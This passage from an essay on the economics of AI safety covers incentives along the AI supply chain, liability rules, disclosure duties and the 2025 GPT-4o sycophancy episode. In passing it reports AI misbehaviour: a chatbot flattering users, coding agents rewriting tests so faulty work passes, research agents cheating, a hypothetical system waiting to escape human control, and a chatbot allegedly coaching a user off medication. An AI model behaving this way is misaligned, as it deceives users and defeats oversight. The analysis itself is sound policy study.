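3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the deployer's own safety data and n is the provider's, counting the training the model already had as one unit. The constant a covers production and any accident costs that data can't remove. The second term is the accident cost that data can reduce, and β determines how quickly it falls. The provider's data are less relevant to a deployer's business than the deployer's own, so n is raised to a power ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred units from the provider count as much as ten of the deployer's own. The sum k + n^ρ is the deployer's *effective* safety data.

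Lower costs help a deployer twice, since it earns more on each sale and also sells more. Tsoy combines the two gains in one number, A, which is the rate at which a deployer's profit rises as its cost per unit falls:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))·M·q* / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

q* = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

M is the size of the market, w is what it costs the provider to run the model for each unit sold, and q* is roughly how much each deployer sells per customer. The deployers' products can be more or less alike, which γ measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If a unit of data costs a deployer λ, it adds data until its effective total reaches:

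k_m = (β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

These expressions are approximations that hold when accident costs are small and access to the AI model doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business.

Suppose there are four deployers, with invented values of γ = 0.5, a + w = 0.3, M = 4,375,000, b = 0.01, β = 1 and λ = 1. The unit of money is the cost of one piece of a deployer's own data. Then q* is 0.2, A is 1,000,000, and each deployer aims for √10,000, or 100, units of effective safety data. At that point, one more unit of data would cost 1 and save about 1 in accident costs.

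### Why competing deployers may do more than suits the industry

To maximize their total profit, the four deployers and the provider would stop at 71 units. When one travel agency's chatbot has fewer accidents, the agency can sell more, but some of its new customers come from the other three. The business it takes from them adds to its own profit but not to the industry's total. In the example, this business makes up exactly half of a deployer's gain.

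So competition pushes deployers to be more careful than they would collectively like. Customers benefit because lower costs mean lower prices. Market welfare, which Tsoy defines as the customers' gain plus the industry's profit, is highest at 106 units of care, slightly more than the deployers choose.

Market welfare still leaves out the uncompensated harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy includes in an appendix. If this harm is as large as the deployers' own accident costs, and enough data could remove it entirely, the best level by Tsoy's formula is 141 units.

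| What the calculation counts | Gain rate (A) | Effective safety data per deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the whole industry | 500,000 | 71 |
| Each deployer's own profit | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Industry profit and customers' gain from the product | 1,125,000 | 106 |
| The same, less uncompensated harm to customers | 2,000,000 | 141 |

The last figure would be lower if training could not remove all of the harm. Making the product cheaper would then increase sales and therefore accidents.

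More competition can make customers less safe. With eight deployers instead of four, each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs, so its safety target falls from 100 units to 82. That is still well above the 45 units that would maximise the industry's profit.

### Why the provider does too little

One unit of the provider's safety data helps all four deployers, which makes the provider an efficient place to do the work. But it has no accident costs of its own to reduce, so its only reward is a higher access fee, and it has already spent the money by the time it negotiates that fee. Each deployer then shares the benefit with the provider according to their bargaining power. If φ is the provider's share, λp is what it pays for a unit of data, and deployers pay a fixed subscription, the provider chooses:

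n = (m·φ·ρ·λ / λp)^(1/(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and λp = 0.2, the provider supplies 25 units. If everyone coordinated, φ would drop out of the formula and the provider would supply 100 units.

Going from 25 units of data to 100 would cost the provider 15. Effective data from the provider would rise from 5 units to 10, which would save each of the four deployers 5 units of its own data, or 20 in total. The industry would be better off by 5. But the provider would recover only half of the 20 through higher fees, so it would lose 5 and doesn't make the investment. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, because the deployers would together be willing to pay for the extra data but don't do so when each negotiates separately.

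The form of the fee also matters. If deployers pay by the amount of text the model processes, the provider supplies only about 19 units, because a per-use fee discourages sales and leaves less to share.

In this example, the provider's shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the chatbot more dangerous. Because the provider supplies 5 units instead of 10, each deployer adds 95 units instead of 90. The deployer's customers get 100 units of effective data either way.

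The result is different when the provider's data are so cheap that the deployers add none. If λp were 0.005, the provider would supply 126 units of effective data. That amount happens to maximise industry profit, but market welfare would be highest at 165 units. No deployer would fill this gap, because each would have stopped at 100 units on its own.

A similar gap could open wherever deployers cannot do the work themselves. A travel agency can add examples about cancelled bookings, but it would have a much harder time finding out whether the model hides its mistakes. If the provider doesn't check for that, probably no one else in the chain will.

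### How far the result reaches

The model gives a reason to expect customers' wishes to influence a developer even when the developer is never blamed for an accident. But Tsoy restricts it to lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and says that it does not account for catastrophic risks. Harm to outsiders is also missing. When a scammer uses a deployer's chatbot to write to strangers, the strangers' losses appear in none of the four rows of the table. Including them would raise the best level but leave the deployers' choice unchanged.

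Tsoy's main model also has a single provider. In an appendix, Tsoy discusses rivals informally and finds that they lower the access fee but do not change safety investment, provided that switching between providers is difficult. In the simplest version, deployers match with providers at random before anyone has invested in safety, so a provider cannot win business by being safer than its rivals, as optimists about market incentives would hope. The actual market has several large providers, so the model may underestimate providers' incentive to invest in safety.

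In another respect it may overestimate the incentive, because everyone in it knows what accidents cost, so Spence's problem doesn't arise. If a deployer noticed only a quarter of the accident costs it bears, perhaps because dissatisfied customers leave without saying why, it would act as if b were 0.0025 and aim for 50 units instead of 100. Its accident costs per sale would double.

Businesses are probably better judges than individual users. A travel agency can keep records of thousands of conversations and count how many contained bad advice, while a traveller sees only one. OpenAI's report that developers preferred InstructGPT is consistent with this, though OpenAI was selling the product. But even a well-informed business has a reason to pay only for fixing faults that harm it. Tsoy's paper is theoretical and has no data on what deployers pay for safety.

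### Safety rules that help and rules that backfire

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers investment in safety, as long as the companies stay in the market. In the example, a rule requiring deployers to have 90 units of effective data would change nothing, since they already have 100. A rule requiring more than 100 would raise the amount but reduce profits, and might lead deployers to give up the model. A rule requiring the provider to supply 100 units would cost the provider 5 and save the deployers 10 after fees, and the deployers' customers would still get 100 units.

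*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule can make a product less safe. Its simplest model has one provider and one deployer, who agree in advance how to share the revenue. The provider then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the amount it adds.

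Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625, and keeps about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's previous 0.5. The provider can stop investing, because the deployer must now supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The deployer stays because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The provider spends nothing and keeps 0.245, more than before, while the product's safety falls to 0.49. By the same formulas, a weaker floor of 0.38 would lower safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple model, some weak floor will reduce safety whenever the two parties share the revenue, however they divide it.

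Rules for both parties can have the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have preferred this from the start, but neither could rely on the other to follow through. The deployer moves last, and without a rule it would profit more by adding less safety than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

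The two papers disagree because their deployers respond differently when the provider invests less. Without a rule, the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 however much the provider has invested, so a provider that cuts its investment gets a less safe product and less revenue. A weak floor changes this by forcing the deployer to make up the difference. Tsoy's deployers always make up the difference, with or without a rule. But Tsoy's provider bargains after it has invested, so investing less lowers its fee, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model the shares are already fixed.

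Real supply chains could resemble either model. A weak rule for deployers seems most likely to backfire where long contracts settle the provider's income before it does its safety work, and where deployers can patch a poor AI model well enough to comply. Neither paper tests its model on real contracts.

Tsoy also considers making the provider pay for some of the accidents. Moving part of the existing cost from the deployers to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the deployers more. Adding a new cost usually increases safety investment, unless so much of the cost is unavoidable that it mainly makes the business less profitable.

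### A fault that users liked

In the models above, a customer who receives a worse product is less satisfied with it. That assumption did not hold, at least at first, for an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot at the time, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

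OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. In a blog post, *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) recalls having criticised the first as "relatively thin" and compares the second to a good report on a technical outage. OpenAI had an interest in how the events were described, but much of what it reported is unflattering to the company.

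The fault came partly from an attempt to listen to customers. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the signals that reward the model during training. It had also made other changes, such as to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

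A model can learn to flatter users even though nobody decided that it should. Suppose a candid answer scores 2 on the main training signal and 0 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4, and the model learns to flatter.

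OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

The doubts came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of its tests before release measured sycophancy.

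OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers from users and its own experts' unease. It went with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

It released the update on 24 and 25 April and watched how people responded over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

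OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to the judgement of expert testers. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Volunteers would try some new models before everyone else.

The speed of the reversal is an encouraging sign about incentives. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and enough of them objected that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Once the flattery was obvious, keeping it would have been bad for business as well as for users. But neither account gives the results of the A/B test or the number of people who stopped using ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell how much lost customers, embarrassment or the company's principles drove the decision.

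The episode is less encouraging about what customers reward before a fault becomes widely known. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, but they may not learn whether the advice was good until weeks later, if at all. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch more flattery, but some people may remain satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that encourages their mistakes. A milder version of the fault might have passed the A/B test and then drawn no complaints.

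A company that promises to block a release despite good user numbers is in effect promising to overrule its customers for their own benefit. Customers cannot easily reward the company for this, since they never see the version it held back.

### Which faults a customer can see

Customers can notice some of the faults that worry safety researchers much more easily than others. A wrong answer is the easiest to notice, at least for someone able to check it. Flattery is harder to notice because it can please the person it harms, and the victims of misuse may not be customers at all.

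Some misbehaviour is hidden even from an attentive user. Some coding agents, for example, rewrite a test so that faulty work passes. This is what Polinsky and Shavell mean by a concealed harm. Customers may punish the developer severely if they find out, but that prospect can also give the developer a reason to keep quiet.

Other risks arise before a model has customers. A developer may use a powerful model on its own computers for months before selling access to it, and the model could damage systems there or help someone steal confidential work. The research agents that cheated in Chen and colleagues' study were doing the kind of work developers do, with no customer observing them.

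Companies do not always check first for the faults that customers notice most. According to OpenAI, before April 2025 the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Its tests for invented facts and deception mainly tracked progress, although invented facts are among the faults that customers notice most. Something other than customer complaints must have led the company to prioritize misuse, such as concern about regulation, fear of scandal or the convictions of its staff. The table therefore describes only the pressure from customers.

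| Fault | Would a customer notice? | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Usually, if able to check them | Complaints and lost business |
| Flattery | Often not in a single answer; more easily when it is extreme | Better ratings at first, possibly less trust later |
| Misuse by others | Mostly through news reports | Small, unless there is a scandal |
| Hidden misbehaviour | Not until something breaks or someone investigates | None while hidden, possibly large once exposed |
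| Risks inside the developer's own premises | No, because no customer is involved | None, unless an incident becomes public or delays a product |

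## Harm to outsiders and the reach of liability

A fault in a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian or the car's owner, but only the owner's safety helps sell the car. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use a similar case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to explain why companies can be expected to spend too little on protecting people who are not their customers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, calls the mismatch between companies' incentives and society's interest a market failure. The short passage on this is the nearest thing to an official statement of the problem. It cites six works: a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation, a paper on short-termism in finance, two papers on AI policy and one on AI-generated intimate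 images. It gives no figure for what AI developers spend on safety or ought to spend. The reasoning is sound for any industry, so evidence from pollution and tobacco is relevant, but it cannot show how large the mismatch is in AI.

### Which harms escape the company

Some harms are spread across so many people that no one has enough reason to sue. Suppose AI-written articles make it slightly harder to know what to believe online, and this costs each of 300 million readers ten cents a year in wasted time. The total is $30m a year, but no reader loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

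Courts can combine small claims in a class action. Polinsky and Shavell mention one over diet drugs whose settlement covered about six million people. But those people had all taken a particular drug, while someone misled by an article may not know that an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. Several developers' models also contribute to the same loss of trust, so one company's restraint would barely reduce it.

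Harm to users can also be spread across many people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the time and money people spend checking a model's outputs before using them and correcting decisions based on false ones. A company can lose customers over this, but not over harm to readers who never chose to use its model.

Other harms appear late or are hard to trace. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of $100m due in ten years is worth about $39m today, and the executives who approved the release may have left by then. If victims can prove where the harm came from in only one case out of ten, the expected payment falls to about $4m in today's money. Bengio and colleagues say that tracing a harm to a design choice is especially difficult because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. They expect AI agents that work with little human oversight to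 make responsibility even less certain.

A company may pay for only a small part of the largest harms it causes, even when they are easy to trace. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant points out that developers could gain trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy. If that AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The participant calls this "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one person's argument, not a finding of the survey, and it leaves out the developers' own wish to stay alive, which may make them careful even when financial incentives do not.

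### Safety knowledge that rivals can use

Askell and colleagues expect companies to provide too few benefits to outsiders for the same reason that they do too little about harms. One such benefit is knowledge about safety, which is partly a public good. Many companies can use the same method without depleting it, and the company that found it cannot easily stop others from copying it once it is published.

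Suppose a method of detecting hidden misbehaviour costs $40m to develop and would be worth $15m to each of five developers. Their combined gain of $75m would justify the cost, but a developer that paid for the work alone and published the result would lose $25m. If it kept the method secret, it might win another $10m of business from its rivals. It would still lose $15m, and the other four would go without a method they could have copied almost for free.

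Knowledge of safety methods is only partly public because companies can keep it secret. The more a company relies on safety to attract customers, the more reason it has to keep its best methods to itself. Companies do publish some of them. OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT in enough detail for others to follow, which may have helped its reputation and recruitment.

A company might also share a method because it fears a rival's accident. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulatory markets for AI, notes that a disaster could harm every AI company by provoking a government backlash and an "AI winter", a slump in the whole field. Suppose an accident at any of the five developers would cost each of them $2bn in lost sales and new restrictions. If publishing the method lowered the chance of an accident at a rival by half a percentage point, the publisher would save $10m in expected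 losses, enough to make up for the business it gave away.

This gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety, but less reason to take care over its own models. The company that causes the accident considers its own $2bn loss but ignores the $8bn its rivals lose and the harm to the public that provoked the backlash. Its rivals may not suffer at all. Tylenol's rivals gained the market share it lost after the poisonings. According to *Both eyes open*, AI companies are also unlikely to bear the costs of misinformation or of damage to critical infrastructure.

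### Making the company pay

How much of these costs the company pays depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it did not take enough care. In economic models, enough care is the amount that is best for society.

Negligence can be hard to prove in AI cases because the victim has to identify something reasonable that the company should have done differently, and researchers are unsure which precautions work. Strict liability removes this requirement and lets the company, which knows its own model best, decide which checks are worth their cost.

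The case for negligence is that strict liability charges a company for harm to outsiders without crediting it for the good it does them. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100m, bring outsiders $300m in benefits the developer can't charge for, and cause them $200m of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society would gain $200m from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $100m by releasing it, so it would keep the model off the market. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and would release it. But if the model brought outsiders no benefits, the developer would still release it under negligence, and society would lose $100m.

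Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it accounts better for such outside benefits, but proposes two changes. Courts would recognise some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They would also let a victim go before a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. This would give victims much of what they want from strict liability, but only for the more flagrant failures.

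Under either rule, the victim still has to prove causation. A person who loses money to an AI-written scam message may be able to show that a particular model wrote it, but the developer can reply that the scammer would have written something just as convincing without the model.

### More damage than the company is worth

Even a court with perfect information cannot collect money that a company doesn't have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. To that person, the accident is no worse than one costing $30,000. His model works much like the spending model in the first section. Care costs x and lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). Society would weigh the whole loss, but under strict liability an injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than the loss, weighs only those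 assets and minimises:

x + p(x)·y

If y is low enough, the injurer takes no care at all. Above that point, care rises with assets.

Suppose an AI company worth $50bn has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1tn in damage. The expected harm is $1bn. The company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $50m. Even if every victim sues and wins, the company bears only a twentieth of the expected harm (s = 0.05 in the spending model).

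Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk. It would save society $500m in expected harm, so it is worth installing at any price below that. Under strict liability, it would reduce the company's expected payment from $50m to $25m, so the company would pay at most $25m for it. Negligence gives a stronger incentive if the courts would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, because a company that installs it then escapes liability and saves the full $50m.

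| What the company is worth | Expected payment under strict liability, without the safeguard | Most it would pay for the safeguard under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $5m | $2.5m | $5m |
| $50bn | $50m | $25m | $50m |
| $500bn | $500m | $250m | $500m |
| $1tn | $1bn | $500m | $500m |

Under negligence, a company worth half the possible $1tn of damage has enough reason to install the safeguard whenever society would want it to, while under strict liability the company must be worth the full $1tn. This agrees with Shavell's result that the problem is less severe under negligence. But this holds only if the company knows what the courts will expect. A court cannot easily blame a company for leaving out a safeguard against a danger nobody has discovered, and looking for unknown dangers is a large part of safety work.

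Limited assets also make a company too willing to take on a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Insurance could provide more money for victims, but the company has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover against the $1tn harm would cost $1bn, of which $950m would pay for losses the company would otherwise leave to its victims. Under strict liability in Shavell's model, injurers who are indifferent to risk never buy cover if their assets are smaller than the possible harm. Those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets exceed a critical level.

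A government can require companies to carry insurance, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this remedy. In the example, $100bn of compulsory cover would cost the company $100m at a fair price. With the $50m it already expects to lose, the company would then face 15% of the expected harm instead of 5%.

Whether the company would do more checking depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer could confirm that the safeguard worked, and halved the premium in response, the safeguard would be worth $75m to the company. If it couldn't, the premium would stay the same and the safeguard would still be worth only $25m. In his 1986 paper, Shavell suggests that insurers can verify a physical safety device more easily than the quality of a nuclear operator's training. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer ran a test,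 but would find it much harder to tell how seriously the staff had looked for trouble.

Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements can also exclude people who would have been careful. Shavell warns that such rules may undesirably keep parties with few assets out of an activity. In AI, those parties could be start-ups and university labs, which already struggle to pay for large models.

### The suits against chatbot makers

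Most of the prominent suits so far concern chatbots and their users. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three new suits against OpenAI on 16 October. The parents of a 15-year-old boy say that months of conversation with ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and two other plaintiffs say that the chatbot manipulated them into psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the claims.

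According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the boy's parents also accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations. They say he brought up suicide with ChatGPT 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI warned neither them nor the authorities. If courts accept such an argument, a company could owe damages for failing to act on what its monitoring could detect.

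On 27 October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, also sued OpenAI. They say that GPT-4o drew up a plan to taper her off her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family's lawyers cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the guardrail she needed. This is a clever answer to the main difficulty in proving negligence, because it points to a precaution the company already used elsewhere.

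Proving causation may be harder. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and a low level of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that these findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death, and that the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care and that the company's newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. It had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after her estimated death.

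Eight states have also filed separate suits alleging harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

If a chatbot counts as a product, product liability lets a victim argue that its design was defective, as well as that the company was careless. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot app's alleged role in a teenager's suicide, but only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The court did not decide whether the app caused the death.

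Even a broad definition of a product would leave gaps in liability. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability has limited reach when a developer gives its model away openly or uses it only internally. Internal use may involve no sale, although the model could still harm outsiders.

The people harmed in these suits had used the chatbots themselves. The suits may give OpenAI and its competitors more reason to look for faults that endanger users, but they will show less about how courts would treat a claim by a stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model.

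### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulators act. He favours strict liability for some AI harms. Because some harms could be too large for any company to pay for, he would also have courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

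In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil considers a minor accident that shows an AI system is not acting as intended. A system more aware of its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the harm from the accident but not the risk of catastrophe the developer had taken. Since nobody can collect damages for that risk after a catastrophe, Weil wants the developer to pay for it after the minor accident.

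The $50bn company in the example leaves $950m of the expected harm out of its calculations. Suppose it also faces a 10% chance of a near miss of the same kind. Punitive damages of $9.5bn for each near miss would make up the difference, and the company could pay them. If the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 200, the award would have to be $190bn, almost four times what the company is worth. In this case, the scheme can close the gap only if near misses are at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his approach would not work well if decision-makers at AI companies expect near misses to be rare.

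Weil also accepts, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. If a cheap patch stopped nine out of ten near misses in the example, the expected punitive damages would fall from $950m to $95m while the chance of a $1tn disaster stayed the same. He would therefore base the award on how much reducing the risk of the smaller harm also reduces the risk of the larger one. Courts would then have to estimate that relationship, which researchers cannot yet measure well.

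Existing US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing the sum on a disaster that did not happen. Legislatures are more likely than courts to introduce such damages. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about relying on liability, partly because it can discourage developers from investigating risks. He wants regulators or independent experts to check companies' work before harm occurs.

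### Whether the market makes liability unnecessary

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability is often not worth its cost. Companies already have a reason to make safe products if customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards, so only the additional safety from liability counts as a benefit. The few studies they found of widely sold products detected no such improvement. The two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

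Their argument depends on market forces and regulation being strong, which they think is most likely for products that sell widely. ChatGPT sells widely, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of releasing it. When millions of users can see a fault, a lawsuit may add little to the pressure already on the company.

The families' suits concern faults that were much less visible. Other customers could not see what ChatGPT was telling Wan, so they had no reason to leave until her case became public. Regulation may not make up for this, since Ramakrishnan describes the rules governing the development and release of such models as "anemic". Polinsky and Shavell could reply that publicity will put pressure on companies as more cases come to light, but much of that publicity has come from the lawsuits, so it is hard to credit the market with pressure that liability helped create.

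They also exclude strangers from their sceptical conclusion, such as people who lose their catch to spilled oil or who live beside a chemical plant that explodes. These victims are not customers, so they cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, and the case for liability is stronger. The same holds for the target of an AI-assisted scam. In a trillion-dollar disaster, though, neither customers nor courts can take more from a company than it has.

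## Why a company may prefer not to find out

A lawsuit can expose a company's internal test results, memos and messages. If they prove that the company knew about a danger, it may owe more in damages than a company that never looked. Liability can therefore discourage companies from looking for faults, even though it also gives them a reason to fix them.

A bad finding can also harm a company outside court. The law may require the company to report it to a regulator, or an employee may leak it. Managers may also have to delay the product, because someone would have to defend releasing it after a bad result, whereas releasing an untested product may just mean keeping to the schedule.

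Avoiding a finding is much easier than hiding one, because a company can hide a result only if everyone who saw it stays silent. If it turns down a study, it can say that the budget was tight or the method weak. This will often be true, and outsiders have little chance of telling when it isn't.

### A test that does not pay

Suppose a test costs $1m and has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would cost $40m to fix. If the fault exists and nobody fixes it, it does $100m of harm. The company would have to pay $30m of this if it didn't know about the fault and $60m if it did.

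| What the company does | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $6m | $20m |
| Tests, and fixes the fault if it finds one | $9m | $9m |
| Tests, but leaves the fault alone | $13m | $21m |

The company saves $3m by staying ignorant, although society would save $11m if it tested and fixed what it found.

Punishing companies more harshly for what they knew would not make them test. If the $60m rose to $600m, the company would still fix any fault it found, so testing would still cost it $9m and ignorance $6m. The law has to make ignorance more expensive instead. If it charges $60m for what the company *should* have known, ignorance costs $12m and the company tests. Any charge above $45m would be enough, since that covers the $40m repair and the $5m average cost of finding a fault.

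A court can impose such a charge only if it can say what a reasonable company would have found. If the court might fail to establish this and charge only $30m, the company tests only if it thinks the higher charge is more likely than not. That is plausible for a fault that other developers routinely test for, but much less so for one that nobody has described yet.

The extra charge for knowing about a fault does most damage when a company has another reason to run the test. Suppose the test would also earn $2m by improving the product. If a company that knew about the fault paid the same $30m as one that didn't, it would test, because testing would cost $5m after the product gain. It would then leave the fault unfixed, but it would at least know about it. With the $60m charge, testing costs $7m and the company doesn't test, so a law meant to punish callousness prevents research that the company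 would have done for commercial reasons.

Cheap repairs make testing more attractive, as long as the finding has no other consequences. If the fault cost only $20m to fix, testing would cost $5m and the company would go ahead. But if the finding also helped people harmed by earlier versions win $10m, testing would cost $7m and the company would again prefer not to know.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

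Requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

In the simplest case, testing is free and buyers know this. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers will suspect that a seller that keeps quiet tested its product and got a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. But if the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that keeps quiet hasn't tested. It can then skip testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

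Testing usually costs money, and buyers can't tell which sellers have paid for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this case. In an invented example of the paper's argument, a product will do $20, $60 or $100 of harm to its average buyer, each equally likely, and sellers can charge a dollar more for every dollar of harm that buyers expect to avoid. Half of the sellers have tested their products.

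If disclosure is voluntary, sellers that test publish a result of $20 or $60 of harm and withhold a result of $100. For every seller withholding a bad result, three others are silent because they never tested, and buyers expect $60 of harm from each of those. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect $70 of harm from any silent seller, the average of one $100 and three $60s.

| Seller | Harm buyers expect if disclosure is voluntary | Harm buyers expect if disclosure is mandatory |
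|---|---|---|
| Tested, true harm $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Tested, true harm $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Tested, true harm $100 | $70 | $100 |
| Not tested | $70 | $60 |
| Average for a seller that tests | $50 | $60 |
| Gain from testing | $20 | $0 |

A seller that can withhold bad results gains $20 per customer by testing. Under mandatory disclosure it gains nothing, because the losses from bad results offset the gains from good ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, the seller still gains something under mandatory disclosure, because knowing its product's risk lets it set a better price, but it always gains less than under voluntary disclosure.

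Whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better for society depends on the case. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything sellers know, but voluntary disclosure leads sellers to learn more, and they publish the good news they find. If a regulator could decide exactly how much each company tested, Polinsky and Shavell would favour mandatory disclosure without reservation. But regulators know too little to do that. As an example, Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

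Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a regulator that can catch companies withholding results and fine them. Stricter enforcement discourages selective reporting but "crowds out information search", so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

Strict liability would avoid the trade-off in Polinsky and Shavell's model. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes wants to know how much there will be, and buyers who expect full compensation don't care what the company discloses. Few AI developers face anything like this liability, and the largest harms would exceed what they could pay.

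By contrast, Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. The table shows how this could happen, since the $20 gain comes entirely from changing what buyers believe and no product in the example becomes safer. Shavell distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that raises the value of the thing sold. A safety test that leads a developer to repair its model provides the second kind of information, so too much testing seems a smaller danger for AI than too little.

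### When buyers can punish silence

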